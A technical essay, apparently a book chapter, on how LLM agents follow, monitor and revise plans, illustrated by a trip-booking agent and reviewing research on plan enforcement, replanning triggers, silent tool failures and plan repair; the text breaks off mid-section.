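### Giving each step to a fresh executor

Another remedy is to start each step with a new context. The short executor calls described earlier do this to save tokens, but it also keeps the current step prominent. The hotel executor would see the flight dates but none of the pages from the flight search, and it would return a short report when it finished. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of the company's advice, says such an executor may use tens of thousands of tokens and return only 1,000 to 2,000.

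The short report may leave out something that matters later. *Context Engineering* includes an objection from Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, that actions carry implicit decisions, so agents working on the same task should share their full histories. Suppose the hotel executor notices that reception closes at 10 p.m. but decides this is fine because the flight lands at 5 p.m., and reports only the address and the nights booked. The dinner executor then reserves a table for 9 p.m., and the researcher gets back after reception has closed and can't get in.

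The planner could ask for check-in times in the report, but only if it foresees the problem. Ji recommends shortening the history in ways the agent can reverse, such as dropping a web page's text but keeping its address. A later executor can then look up the missing detail if it realises it needs to.

### Letting code walk through the plan

The third remedy takes the order of the steps out of the model's hands. The two loops below use the same plan:

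```
Plan as context:
    context = task + plan
    run the step-by-step loop until the model says it has finished

Plan as control flow:
    for each step in plan:
        result = executor(task, step, earlier results)
        add step, result to record
```

In the first loop, the model can skip the registration and still report that the trip is ready. In the second, the harness always dispatches that step, though the executor can still do it badly.

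The harness can also limit which tools the model may choose during a step. Ji explains that Manus does this without removing tool descriptions, since changing them would invalidate the cache and confuse the model about its earlier calls. Its tool names start with shared prefixes, such as "browser" or "shell", and the harness can restrict the model to tools with a given prefix. A similar rule could restrict the Lisbon agent to hotel tools during step 2.

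Code can enforce a rule only if it can check whether an action complies. *StateGate* makes this a condition of its argument that software enforcement doesn't weaken as the context grows. The harness can check whether a room costs €450 or less, but it needs a model or a person to decide whether a restaurant suits a client dinner. The harness also can't improvise, which was part of Agre and Chapman's objection to treating plans as programs.

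### Testing advice against enforcement

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, by Oota, Herrera and colleagues (September 2026), makes the most direct comparison between a plan as context and a plan as control flow. It tests the two conditions described earlier, in which the plan either is context for a generic executor or determines which specialised executor runs, and adds a third in which the agent has no plan. The four kinds of plan are fixed, sequential, hierarchical and search. Oota and colleagues also ran all four specialised executors on every task, regardless of which kind of plan the model would have chosen.

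The tests covered 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 1,341 website tasks in Mind2Web, 204 in WebArena and 500 real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, generally with three random seeds for each combination. All three are small or inexpensive by the standards of late 2026.

A rule-based checker tested whether agents with a plan in their context followed it, by matching their actions to the plan's steps. A run passed if every step the checker could score appeared in the plan's order, even if the agent also took other actions. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, overall and by number of steps in the plan.

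| Benchmark | Model | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27.4 | 36.7 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 23.7 | 36.5 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| | Gemma-4 | 21.5 | 49.6 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.6 | 39.2 | 31.2 | 10.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36.1 | 31.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| | Gemma-4 | 28.2 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 25.4 | 25.6 | 15.5 | 21.2 |
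| | Qwen3.6 | 23.5 | 22.3 | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| | Gemma-4 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 64.1 | 45.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 39.7 | 18.4 |
| | Gemma-4 | 61.4 | 65.9 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1 per cent on SWE-bench. Its discussion also puts WebArena at 66 to 69 per cent, which doesn't match the table.

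The measure itself accounts for part of the fall with plan length, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If an agent had a constant 80 per cent chance of following each step, it would complete about 37 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 23 per cent of those with six or seven. DeepSeek's results on ALFWorld are close to that, at 36.7 and 21.4 per cent. Qwen's and Gemma's results fell faster there, so something else, possibly the kind of plan, made long plans harder for them. Gemma kept to 49.4 per cent of its sequential plans on ALFWorld, which averaged 4.3 steps, but to 0.8 per cent of its hierarchical plans, which averaged 10.

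The percentages are also less exact than they look. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35. The checker's kappa was 0.31 with one of them and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but none of these values is high. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the agent followed its plan in one run, which was to move two pillows to a sofa, one after the other. The agent found both on an armchair, tried to take both at once, and then had to go back for the second.

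### Success with each executor

The next table gives the percentage of tasks completed. In the last four columns, one kind of executor handled every task.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Plan as context | Fixed | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
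| | Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| | Gemma-4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| | Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
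| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
| | Gemma-4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |

Putting the plan in the agent's context made little difference. It raised the score in six of the 12 rows and lowered it in the other six, usually by a few points. The specialised executors did much better in some rows, especially on ALFWorld. DeepSeek's success rate there rose from 48 per cent with the plan as context to 84 per cent with the hierarchical executor and 92 per cent with search. Gemma's rose from 15 to 60 per cent with the hierarchical executor. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek did no better with any of the specialised executors than with no plan.

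Search's judge can choose from up to four attempts at each task, each made in a freshly reset environment, which gives search an advantage unrelated to following a plan. On ALFWorld, search averaged more than three attempts per task with DeepSeek. The Lisbon agent couldn't use search for bookings because it can't reset the environment after buying a ticket.

Oota and colleagues therefore gave the agent without a plan three attempts and the same judge. DeepSeek reached 52.6 per cent on ALFWorld, still far below search. The hierarchical executor succeeded in at least one of three attempts 96.3 per cent of the time, higher than search's 91.8. This doesn't show that the executor is better, because search's judge has to choose a run without knowing which succeeded.

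It is fairer to compare the hierarchical executor with the agent without a plan when that agent gets three attempts at each task. On ALFWorld, the agent without a plan solved 60.0 per cent of the tasks at least once, so the hierarchical executor's lead there doesn't depend on extra attempts. Much less of the lead remains on SWE-bench, where the hierarchical executor scored 53.8 per cent against 51.3 with DeepSeek, and 44.9 against 38.1 with Qwen.

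The number of actions allowed may also have affected the results. The paper says all conditions had the same budget, but its appendix lists only a single 24-step cap for each benchmark, not the cap for each condition. The prompts for some executors mention a budget for each subtask. If the cap applied to each subtask or candidate plan, the hierarchical and search executors could have taken many more actions per task than the others. Both generally made more model calls and used more tokens than the other designs. Token use alone can't explain the results, since search did better than the hierarchical executor on ALFWorld with DeepSeek and Qwen while using fewer tokens.

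### Whether following the plan caused the gains

The paper measured whether agents followed a plan in their context, but it assumed that the specialised executors followed theirs, because the harness dispatched the steps in order. Dispatching the steps in order does not ensure that an executor carries them out. The prompts for the fixed, hierarchical and search executors label the step or plan a "HINT" and include an instruction to ignore it if the task needs something else.

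On SWE-bench, it seems that either this happened or the agent ran out of budget. In the one seed with these measurements, DeepSeek's hierarchical executor completed 16 per cent of its planned steps on average and the whole plan in 0.5 per cent of tasks. It was still DeepSeek's most successful design on that benchmark, so its advantage can't have come from carrying out the plan in full.

The fixed executor is the closest test of enforcement by itself, because it follows one plan without revising it or making a second attempt. Compared with supplying the plan as context, it raised DeepSeek's score by 7.6 points on ALFWorld and about one point on SWE-bench, but lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. It raised Gemma's score by 36 points on ALFWorld and 12 on SWE-bench. Enforcing step order may therefore matter most for models that do badly in an ordinary loop.

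The hierarchical design divides the task into small pieces, gives each one to a worker with instructions for that piece, and passes summaries back up. The first two changes resemble the fresh executors described above, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the control flow. Worked examples might help as much as either. The paper cites AdaPlanner, a 2023 agent that revised its plans and also scored 91.8 per cent on ALFWorld, using GPT-3 and six expert demonstrations.

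Plan quality doesn't explain the differences either. A judge model rated each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 when they served only as context and 2.53 with search, even though search succeeded almost twice as often. Across individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success was never stronger than 0.18, which would account for about 3 per cent of the variation in success. But most of the average ratings were near the top of the scale, so the judge may have missed differences in plan quality that could affect success.

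The models were also poor at choosing an executor. When DeepSeek picked one for each ALFWorld task, it scored 72.1 per cent, well below the score from using search for every task. On all the benchmarks, the models' choices did no better than the same choices shuffled at random between tasks. Having DeepSeek reason more before choosing lowered its ALFWorld score to 65.6 per cent, although showing it examples of which executor had worked on similar tasks then raised it to 81.2 per cent. A developer should therefore test the executors on typical tasks and use one throughout, at least with models like these.

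The case against relying on a plan in the context is fairly strong, but the case for any particular replacement is weaker. On at least some tasks, changing the loop around the model helped much more than showing it a plan, but nobody has shown that it helped because the agent followed the plan more closely. Enforcing particular steps can be justified separately, because the researcher may need a step to happen even if it doesn't raise the average success rate.

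For the Lisbon trip, code could dispatch the seven steps in order and check the prices and dates between them, while each executor decided how to search and which buttons to click. The registration step would always run, and the agent couldn't pay for a hotel before it had a confirmed flight. But the loop above moves on whenever an executor returns, even if the airline has just changed the flight to Wednesday. To be useful, it also has to check each step's result against the plan's expected result.

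## Noticing that events no longer match the plan

When the airline moves the Lisbon flight to Wednesday, most of the plan still looks intact. The hotel booking exists, the driver is free and the next step can go ahead. To detect the problem, the agent needs a record of which facts the rest of the plan relies on. The Shakey project developed a method for this in the early 1970s.

### Which steps the facts still support

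STRIPS gave PLANEX more than a list of actions. It also passed on the facts it had used to prove that each action was possible and that the plan reached the goal. From these, Fikes computed a kernel for each point in the plan, which is the set of facts that must be true there for the remaining steps to work. In a plan of *n* steps, the last kernel, *K*<sub>n+1</sub>, contains the facts that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel follows from the one after it:

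*K*<sub>i</sub> = *Pre*<sub>i</sub> ∪ (*K*<sub>i+1</sub> − *Add*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *Pre*<sub>i</sub> is the set of facts that prove step *i*'s preconditions, and *Add*<sub>i</sub> is the set of facts that step *i* makes true. Before step *i*, the robot therefore needs whatever that step requires, plus anything later steps require that step *i* won't supply. PLANEX searched the kernels before every action:

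```
for each kernel, from the last to the first:
    if every fact in it is true:
        if it is the last kernel: stop, the task is complete
        else: carry out the step that follows it, then search again
if no kernel is true: replan
```

Searching from the end lets the robot skip steps whose results already hold. If an action fails and its kernel is still true, the search selects the same action again.

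Fikes traces how Shakey would push three boxes together. The robot heads for the first box, bumps into an obstacle missing from its map, and tries another route. It finds no box where the map shows one, so it takes a picture and corrects the map. The first two boxes are already touching, so PLANEX skips that push and sends the robot next door for the third. The door is closed, and a later step needs it open, so no kernel is true and PLANEX calls for a new plan.

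Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, arranged these facts in a triangle table. Each row lists what one step needs, and each column shows where those facts come from. A simplified table for steps 1, 2 and 4 of the trip might look like this:

| Needed for | True at the start | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: flight | €600 unspent; fare and room on sale | | | |
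| Step 2: hotel | room on sale | travel dates | | |
| Step 4: transfer | car available | landing time | hotel address | |
| Finished trip | | ticket for Tuesday | room for three nights | car booked |

A step's kernel is the rectangle that runs from the step's row to the bottom of the table and includes every column of facts to the left of the step's own column. The kernel for the transfer therefore contains the available car, the landing time, the hotel address, the Tuesday ticket and the room.

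Suppose the airline moves the flight to Wednesday after the agent has booked the flight and the hotel. An agent that checks only the transfer's row finds a car, a landing time and an address, so it books a car for Wednesday. But the transfer's kernel also includes the Tuesday ticket, which the finished trip needs. The agent no longer has a Tuesday ticket, so the transfer's kernel fails, and the hotel's kernel fails for the same reason. The flight's kernel fails too, because it includes the unspent €600, which the agent has now spent. No kernel holds, so the agent needs a new plan.

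If the table had no entry for the money, the flight's kernel would still be true, and PLANEX would buy another ticket. Shakey could repeat a push with little harm, but an agent that spends money needs a table that lists what each step uses up.

The table can also save work. If the researcher's department has already reserved a suitable room, the transfer's kernel is true as soon as the agent has the ticket, so the agent can skip the hotel step.

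The preconditions and expected results in a well-written plan supply most of the entries. The dependency column alone isn't enough, because "needs 1" doesn't specify whether a step relies on the travel dates, the landing time or both. PLANEX had to call a theorem prover to test entries, so Fikes designed the search to test each entry at most once per pass and to rule out every kernel containing a failed entry. The Lisbon agent might have to open the airline's website to test an entry, and the same shortcuts would save calls.

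A triangle table shows what follows from a change only after the agent has detected the change. The robot Shakey had a wrong map from the start and discovered this by bumping into things.

The table also omits the reasons for choosing one plan over another. The planner picked a hotel farther out because three nights near the venue cost €1,000. If that price fell to €430 before the agent booked, every fact in the relevant kernel would still be true, so the agent would still book the distant hotel. To avoid this, the planner could save the deciding fact, "no room near the venue for €450 or less", and the agent could recheck it before paying.

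Monitoring reasons in this way partly answers Agre and Chapman's complaint about the pen on the desk. But a plan can have many more rejected alternatives than steps, so it makes sense to monitor only the few that would be worth changing the plan for. Fikes and colleagues let a robot take a simpler kind of opportunity by replacing the named objects in its plan with variables. If the robot found another box already under a window, it could use that box instead of the one it had planned to push there. In *Triangle Tables* (1985), Nilsson proposed extending the tables into a general language for programming robots.

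### Triggers for language-model agents

Most of the language-model agents described so far have no such table. Their harnesses can use simpler triggers, which differ in what they miss and in the consequences of a false alarm.

A **failed call** is the easiest trigger to detect, because the tool returns an error. This trigger misses calls that succeed but return something wrong or unwelcome, such as the over-budget hotel search. Temporary faults cause false alarms. If a hotel's server is busy for a second, replanning wastes a model call and may lead the agent to abandon a good hotel.

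Checking for a **missing expected result** catches more, including a confirmation with the wrong dates, but only if the planner specified the dates. A late result can cause an expensive false alarm. If the airline takes ten minutes to send its confirmation, an agent that assumes the booking failed may buy a second ticket.

An observation can also **contradict an assumption of a later step**, as the change to Wednesday did. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes an agent that replans when an action fails unexpectedly or when an observation contradicts a precondition of the remaining plan. This check is close to testing a kernel. It misses any assumption that the planner never wrote down, and a false observation, such as a page with last year's conference dates, can make the agent discard a sound plan.

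**Stale information** can be a problem even if the agent has observed nothing new. *EGO2WORLD* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turns 101 cooking videos into simulated kitchens, where an agent sees only part of the room and keeps its own record of where things are. If a step needs an object that the agent hasn't seen for a set number of steps, the agent checks on it before continuing. This age limit misses any change that happens sooner, but if the object hasn't moved, the agent has only made an unnecessary check. For the Lisbon agent, a room price might expire after minutes and the venue's address after weeks.

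**Falling confidence** can prompt a similar check. Qu's agent estimates the probability μ that an unknown precondition is true, along with the uncertainty σ of that estimate. It checks the environment if

|μ − 0.5| < ε or σ > τ

where ε and τ are limits set in advance. Otherwise, it uses the estimate only to rule out candidate plans, and it won't commit to a plan until observed facts support it. On the household tasks in ALFWorld, removing the rule for when to check raised the number of replanning rounds from three to five. Removing the final test against observed facts raised it to six. A confidence trigger misses mistakes that the model is sure about, and its false alarms use up time and tool calls.

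Replanning at a **fixed interval** needs no judgement about what has changed, but the best interval depends on the model and the task, as described earlier. If something changes just after a review, the agent won't notice until the next one, which is too late if it has made a payment in between. Each review of a sound plan also uses a model call and may lead to a needless revision.

Finally, the agent may reach the **end of the plan without success**. Testing for this can catch problems that the other triggers missed, provided the agent looks at whether it met the goal and doesn't just count finished steps. But by then it may have spent the money. If the agent wrongly concludes that it failed, perhaps because a calendar is slow to update, it may arrange part of the trip twice.

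How often an agent replans is a poor guide to how well it works. Cheng and colleagues compared six models as planners. GLM-5 replanned least and had the lowest completion scores, while Gemini 3.1 Pro replanned about four times as often and had the second-highest. The models didn't all complete the same number of tasks, so this isn't a strict ranking, but a low count may mean that an agent is missing problems.

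### Tools that fail silently

Several of these triggers depend on recognising a bad result. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested this with ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks that use simulated tools for jobs such as booking flights and looking up prices. The tasks have four structures, with 100 tasks for each:

- a single chain of tools with no alternatives
- a chain in which a step has a direct substitute
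- a chain in which part of the work can follow either of two routes, each using several tools
- a longer task that combines several such choices

Zhu and colleagues ran every task without a fault and then with each of four kinds of fault, for 2,000 test cases in all. An explicit fault returns an error, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". A silent fault returns a normal-looking answer with the wrong content, such as a negative price or a completed booking with no confirmation number. Either kind can be temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent. If several tools could do the same job, the fault affected whichever one the agent tried first, so an agent couldn't avoid it by luck.

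An agent can fail a task before it ever reaches the fault, so the success rate alone doesn't measure recovery. The benchmark therefore also reports a perturbation recovery rate:

PRR = (runs that met the fault and recovered) / (runs that met the fault)

Recovery means retrying after a temporary fault, finding another route around a permanent one, or stopping if there is no other route. Recovery counts even if the agent later fails for a different reason. A second measure, recovery cost, compares the number of calls the agent made from the fault onwards, *c*, with the minimum it needed, *c*\*. A successful run scores 1 − *c*\*/*c*, so an agent that makes eight calls when it needed only four scores 0.5, and a failed run scores 1.

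The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the nine models completed. The first score in each pair is with a standard prompt, and the second is with a prompt that warned of possible failures.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, temporary | Explicit, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 → 76 | 27 → 40 | 6 → 28 | 6 → 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 | 60 → 65 | 30 → 43 | 7 → 43 | 9 → 34 |
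| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 | 68 → 71 | 35 → 47 | 12 → 26 | 10 → 20 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76 | 60 → 66 | 33 → 37 | 8 → 15 | 9 → 17 |

With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 77 per cent to about 6 per cent under both kinds of silent fault. A language model generated the errors and was told to make each one detectable by common sense or basic logic, without looking anything up. A wrong but plausible hotel price would be harder to catch.

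In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 7 to 43 per cent on temporary silent faults, still well below the 65 per cent it reached when temporary faults were explicit. This suggests that they are too pessimistic about prompting when they conclude that neither larger models nor "superficial prompting strategies" address the problem.

But besides warning models, the prompt told them to look for missing fields and unreasonable values, mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and told them to stop and report the problem if nothing did. The standard prompt required models to complete every part of the task and didn't mention stopping, even though stopping was the right response to a permanent fault in a single chain. When that fault was explicit, the longer prompt raised Gemini's success on single-chain tasks from 9 to 60 per cent. Gemini could notice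 an error message without help, so much of that gain probably came from the instructions on what to do next.

The evidence about larger models is limited. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with about 18 points higher success on fault-free tasks, but only about 5 points higher recovery. The models came from four developers and differed in more than size.

It's also unclear how many false alarms the warning caused. According to the paper's description, the fault-free runs used only the standard prompt, but its results list a second set of fault-free scores under the warning, all within four points of the first set. If those runs did include the warning, it did little harm to overall success, but the scores don't show how often models rejected good data.

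### Interrupting the current task

An agent can notice a problem and still not respond to it. In one ToolMaze example, a model recognised that the data were corrupt but called the next tool anyway. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, from August 2026, measures a similar failure in a cooperative cooking game. The agent watches its partner's moves, estimates which job the partner is doing and should choose a complementary one. In the most open kitchen layout, a standard agent estimated the partner's job correctly 78 per cent of the time, and an agent that replanned in response to contradictions did so 79 per cent of the time. But the standard agent acted against a correct estimate 41 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the replanning agent.

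The contradiction trigger works by asking how likely the partner's recent actions would be if the current estimate were right. If ψ is the estimated job, the agent multiplies the probabilities of up to ten recent actions:

ℓ = ∏ π(*a*<sub>l</sub> | τ<sub>l</sub>, ψ)

Here *a*<sub>l</sub> is an action by the partner, τ<sub>l</sub> is what the agent had observed by then, and π is the probability that someone doing that job would take that action. A value of ℓ below 0.04 counts as a contradiction. The agent calculates ℓ before updating its estimate, because the updated estimate might fit the surprising actions and hide the contradiction.

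Further conditions guard against false alarms. The estimate must have stayed the same for three updates and have a probability of at least 0.65, the agent must be in the middle of a job, and a six-step pause follows each interruption. These safeguards matter because ℓ shrinks as the number of actions grows. Ten actions with a probability of 0.7 each give 0.028, which is below the threshold even though no single action is surprising.

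The study compared this trigger with three others: replanning every ten steps, replanning whenever the partner finished a job or held a relevant item, and replanning when a second language model advised it. The earlier result of 2 replans per episode came from one of nine combinations of kitchen and partner. Across all nine, the contradiction trigger caused 0.3 to 9.3 replans per episode, while the others caused 6 to 169.

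The contradiction trigger earned the highest reward in only three of the nine combinations. In one of the others, it earned 337, while replanning every ten steps earned 515. Rewards often varied by hundreds of points between runs, so the study is good evidence that an agent can replan far less and earn a similar reward, but not that it will earn a higher one.

Interrupting the agent's work seems to have mattered more than telling the planner about the partner. In the combination with 2 replans, an agent that interrupted its work when a contradiction arose, but didn't show the planner its estimate, earned 1,405, while one that showed the estimate but never interrupted earned 1,190. The first design did better in seven of the nine combinations, sometimes only slightly. This fits the earlier evidence that putting a plan in a model's context often isn't enough to make the model act on it.

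The trigger needs a list of the jobs a partner might be doing and a way to predict the actions each job would involve. The Lisbon agent has no comparable model of an airline, so it must rely more on the expectations written in its plan.

### Weighing several observations

A contradiction is only as reliable as the observation behind it. Robots often face this problem because a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can change its answer from one frame to the next. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, point out that comparing every observation with the expected state can then cause constant replanning. Their system instead keeps a probability β for each fact and combines it with the probability *p* suggested by the latest image:

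logit(β<sub>new</sub>) = logit(β) + logit(*p*), where logit(*x*) = log(*x* / (1 − *x*))

Suppose the probability that the robot is holding a book is 0.8, and the vision model's estimate from a new image, *p*, is 0.3. The combined probability is 0.63, and a second image with the same estimate lowers it to 0.42. If the vision model can't determine whether the robot is holding a book, *p* is 0.5 and the probability stays the same.

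The planner collects the most likely states of the world until their probabilities add up to a threshold θ, and then looks for a plan that works in all of them. If a bowl might be inside a closed cabinet, for example, the plan opens the cabinet first. Three events trigger a new plan:

- The plan becomes improbable, because the states it was designed to handle, updated for the actions taken so far, now have a total probability below θ.
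- The next action appears unsafe, which can happen when the vision model was confident from a distance but becomes less sure as the robot approaches.
- The plan ends without reaching the goal.

Azran and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 in simulated homes, comparing their system with one that treated each of the vision model's answers as certain. On medium-length tasks, their system succeeded 57 per cent of the time and called the planner 1.5 times per task, while the other succeeded 21 per cent of the time and called it 6.4 times. On long tasks, their system succeeded 67 per cent of the time with 1.9 planner calls per task, while the other never succeeded and made 10.3.

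The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the triggers from that of the more cautious plans. But on the medium and long tasks, the two systems' first plans were valid equally often, so a large part of the difference probably arose later in the run. The monitoring is slow because the vision model has to answer a question about every fact after each action, and these calls take up most of the running time.

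Combining observations also slows the response to a real change, and it works badly if the same mistake recurs. In one of the paper's examples, a radio behind the robot's gripper causes the vision model to misclassify the robot as holding a book. If the next few images show the same view, the system could become more confident in the error.

The Lisbon agent can apply the same idea without the arithmetic. If a travel forum reports that the airline has cancelled Tuesday's flight, the agent should check the booking before it changes the plan. A cancellation notice on the booking is enough evidence to stop the hotel payment. The agent should also recheck the facts in the payment step's kernel immediately before paying, even if nothing has triggered an alarm, because a missed change does the most damage just before an irreversible step.

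## Choosing between a retry, a repair, a new plan and giving up

Once the Lisbon agent notices a problem, it can retry the failed step unchanged, repair the damaged part of the plan, write a new plan for everything still to do, or give up and hand the task back to the researcher. Many harnesses follow a fixed rule, such as retrying three times or writing a new plan after every failure. It is better to consider how much of the plan relied on the failed step and how much trouble changing the plan would cause the people counting on it.

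### When each response is sound

A **retry** makes sense when the fault is probably temporary and repeating the step can't do harm. A hotel search that fails because the server is busy meets both conditions, but a payment may not. If the airline's website times out during the €600 purchase, the request may never have arrived, or the sale may have gone through and the reply got lost. The agent receives the same error either way, so step 1 of the plan stops after an unclear payment.

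The harness can make a retry safe by giving the payment a unique identifier, saving that identifier before the first attempt, and sending it with every attempt. A service that supports such identifiers will recognise the repeat and return the original result without charging again. If the airline doesn't support them, the agent should check for the booking before it tries again, allowing time for the booking system to update.

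Retries also become less useful quickly. Suppose half of all failures are permanent, and one retry in five fails when the fault is temporary. After one failed retry, the chance that the fault is permanent is 83 per cent, and after two it is 96 per cent. A third retry would succeed only about 3 per cent of the time. This assumes the retries are independent, which is wrong if the agent tries again while the server is still busy. Harnesses therefore often wait longer after each failure.

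A **repair** suits a fault that won't go away on its own but leaves most of the plan intact. If the hotel is full, the agent can book another one and give the driver the new address. It also has to recheck every step that relied on the old hotel, because a sensible local fix can cause problems later. The new hotel might be an hour from the restaurant.

**Replanning** is better when most of the plan depended on the assumption that failed, for example if the organisers move the conference to Porto. The new plan has to start from the current situation, in which the agent may already have a ticket and €600 less to spend. A replanner that receives only the original request might book everything twice.

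**Giving up** is right when no remaining plan is worth carrying out, or when every workable plan needs permission that the agent doesn't have. Models can't be trusted to recognise when to give up on their own, because they rarely recognised unsolvable tasks in the tests described earlier. Giving up may take several steps, such as cancelling the hotel and telling the client that dinner is off.

### Undoing completed steps

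None of these responses can erase a step the agent has already completed. *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes a repair program, SHOPFIXER, that treats the completed part of a plan as frozen. It can reconsider the decisions that led to an action, but it can't reverse the action's effects. The repaired plan consists of the steps already taken, the unexpected event, and a new set of steps.

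To reverse a step it has already taken, the agent has to add another that counteracts it, which database engineers call a compensating action. When the airline moves the flight to Wednesday, the agent might drop Tuesday night from the hotel booking, move the dinner and change the driver's pickup time. Compensation is often incomplete. The agent can cancel the dinner, but the client may already have turned down another invitation for that evening.

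If the agent cancels the old hotel before booking a new one, the researcher may end up with no room. Booking the new one first is safer because the old room allows free cancellation, but the agent will briefly hold two rooms. A harness that limits hotel charges to €450 would block the second booking, so the approved limits need to allow for the overlap.

### Whether repair is easier than planning again

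Patching a plan isn't always less work than writing a new one, as Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*. They studied STRIPS-style plans and framed plan modification as a yes-or-no question: given a plan that solved an old problem, is there a plan for the new problem that keeps at least *k* of the old steps? If the old plan is empty and *k* is zero, this is the same as the planning question of whether the new problem has a solution. A method that could always answer the modification question quickly could therefore also answer the planning question quickly.

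In the worst case, modifying a plan is no easier when the old and new problems are similar. Nebel and Koehler showed that wherever planning is hard, modification is also hard, even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact and the planner can change any number of steps. A planner could start with an empty plan and add the facts in its goal one at a time, modifying the plan after each addition. If every small modification were easy, planning from scratch would be easy too.

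Keeping as many old steps as possible can even make planning harder. Nebel and Koehler found a type of planning problem that a program can solve in polynomial time, so the work grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger. For the same type of problem, revising a plan while keeping the most old steps was NP-complete, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem. They concluded that an agent should try to keep the most steps only when dropping a planned step has a drawback of its own.

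These proofs concern the worst case, and Nebel and Koehler still expected reuse to save time in some situations. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) adapted an existing planner to start from the old plan and compared it with planning from scratch. In practice, repair generally took less computation and preserved more of the old plan.

Fox and colleagues' tests changed only the situation at the start of the plan. Goldman and colleagues tested plans that went wrong partway through, using more than 700 problems in three domains, and also found that repair was faster and more stable than making a new plan. Their repair system, SHOPFIXER, records which earlier step supplied each precondition. When something changes, it finds the first step whose preconditions no longer hold, goes back to the subgoal containing that step, and starts planning again from there. Goldman and colleagues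 argue that stability matters most when people are involved, because radical changes to a plan after a minor disruption confuse them.

### Bold and cautious agents

An agent must decide to reconsider its plan before it can repair or replace it. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff studied how often an agent should reconsider. Using a simulated grid where targets appeared and disappeared, they compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step.

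Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better, since they gave up sooner on goals they could no longer reach and noticed new opportunities. Bratman's argument that commitments save reasoning therefore depends on how long the facts behind a commitment stay true.

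The Lisbon agent can be bolder about the venue than about room prices, which go out of date much sooner.

### Repairing and replanning 700 trips

In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (September 2026), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of revising travel itineraries. They took itineraries that a traveller had accepted and made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable. Of the 500 cases with a single disruption, 375 had a solution. In the other 125, the request required a hotel that had become unavailable, so the right response was to refuse. Another 200 cases, all with solutions, had two or three disruptions at once.

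They tested three methods:

- **Full replanning** used a language model to extract the requirements from the traveller's request. Z3, a program that solves systems of constraints, then looked for an itinerary that met them, without trying to keep anything from the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair** used IPyHOPPER, one of the algorithms covered in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025). IPyHOPPER doesn't use a language model. It simulates the itinerary to find the step that fails and replaces the part of the hierarchy around it. If the replacement doesn't work, it moves up a level and replaces a larger part.
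- **Local editing** let a language model add, replace or delete individual items and left the others untouched. It adapted a system called iTIMO and allowed only a few rounds of corrections.

The last two columns of the table give the figure for one disruption, then the figure for several. The share of items kept covers only successful revisions.

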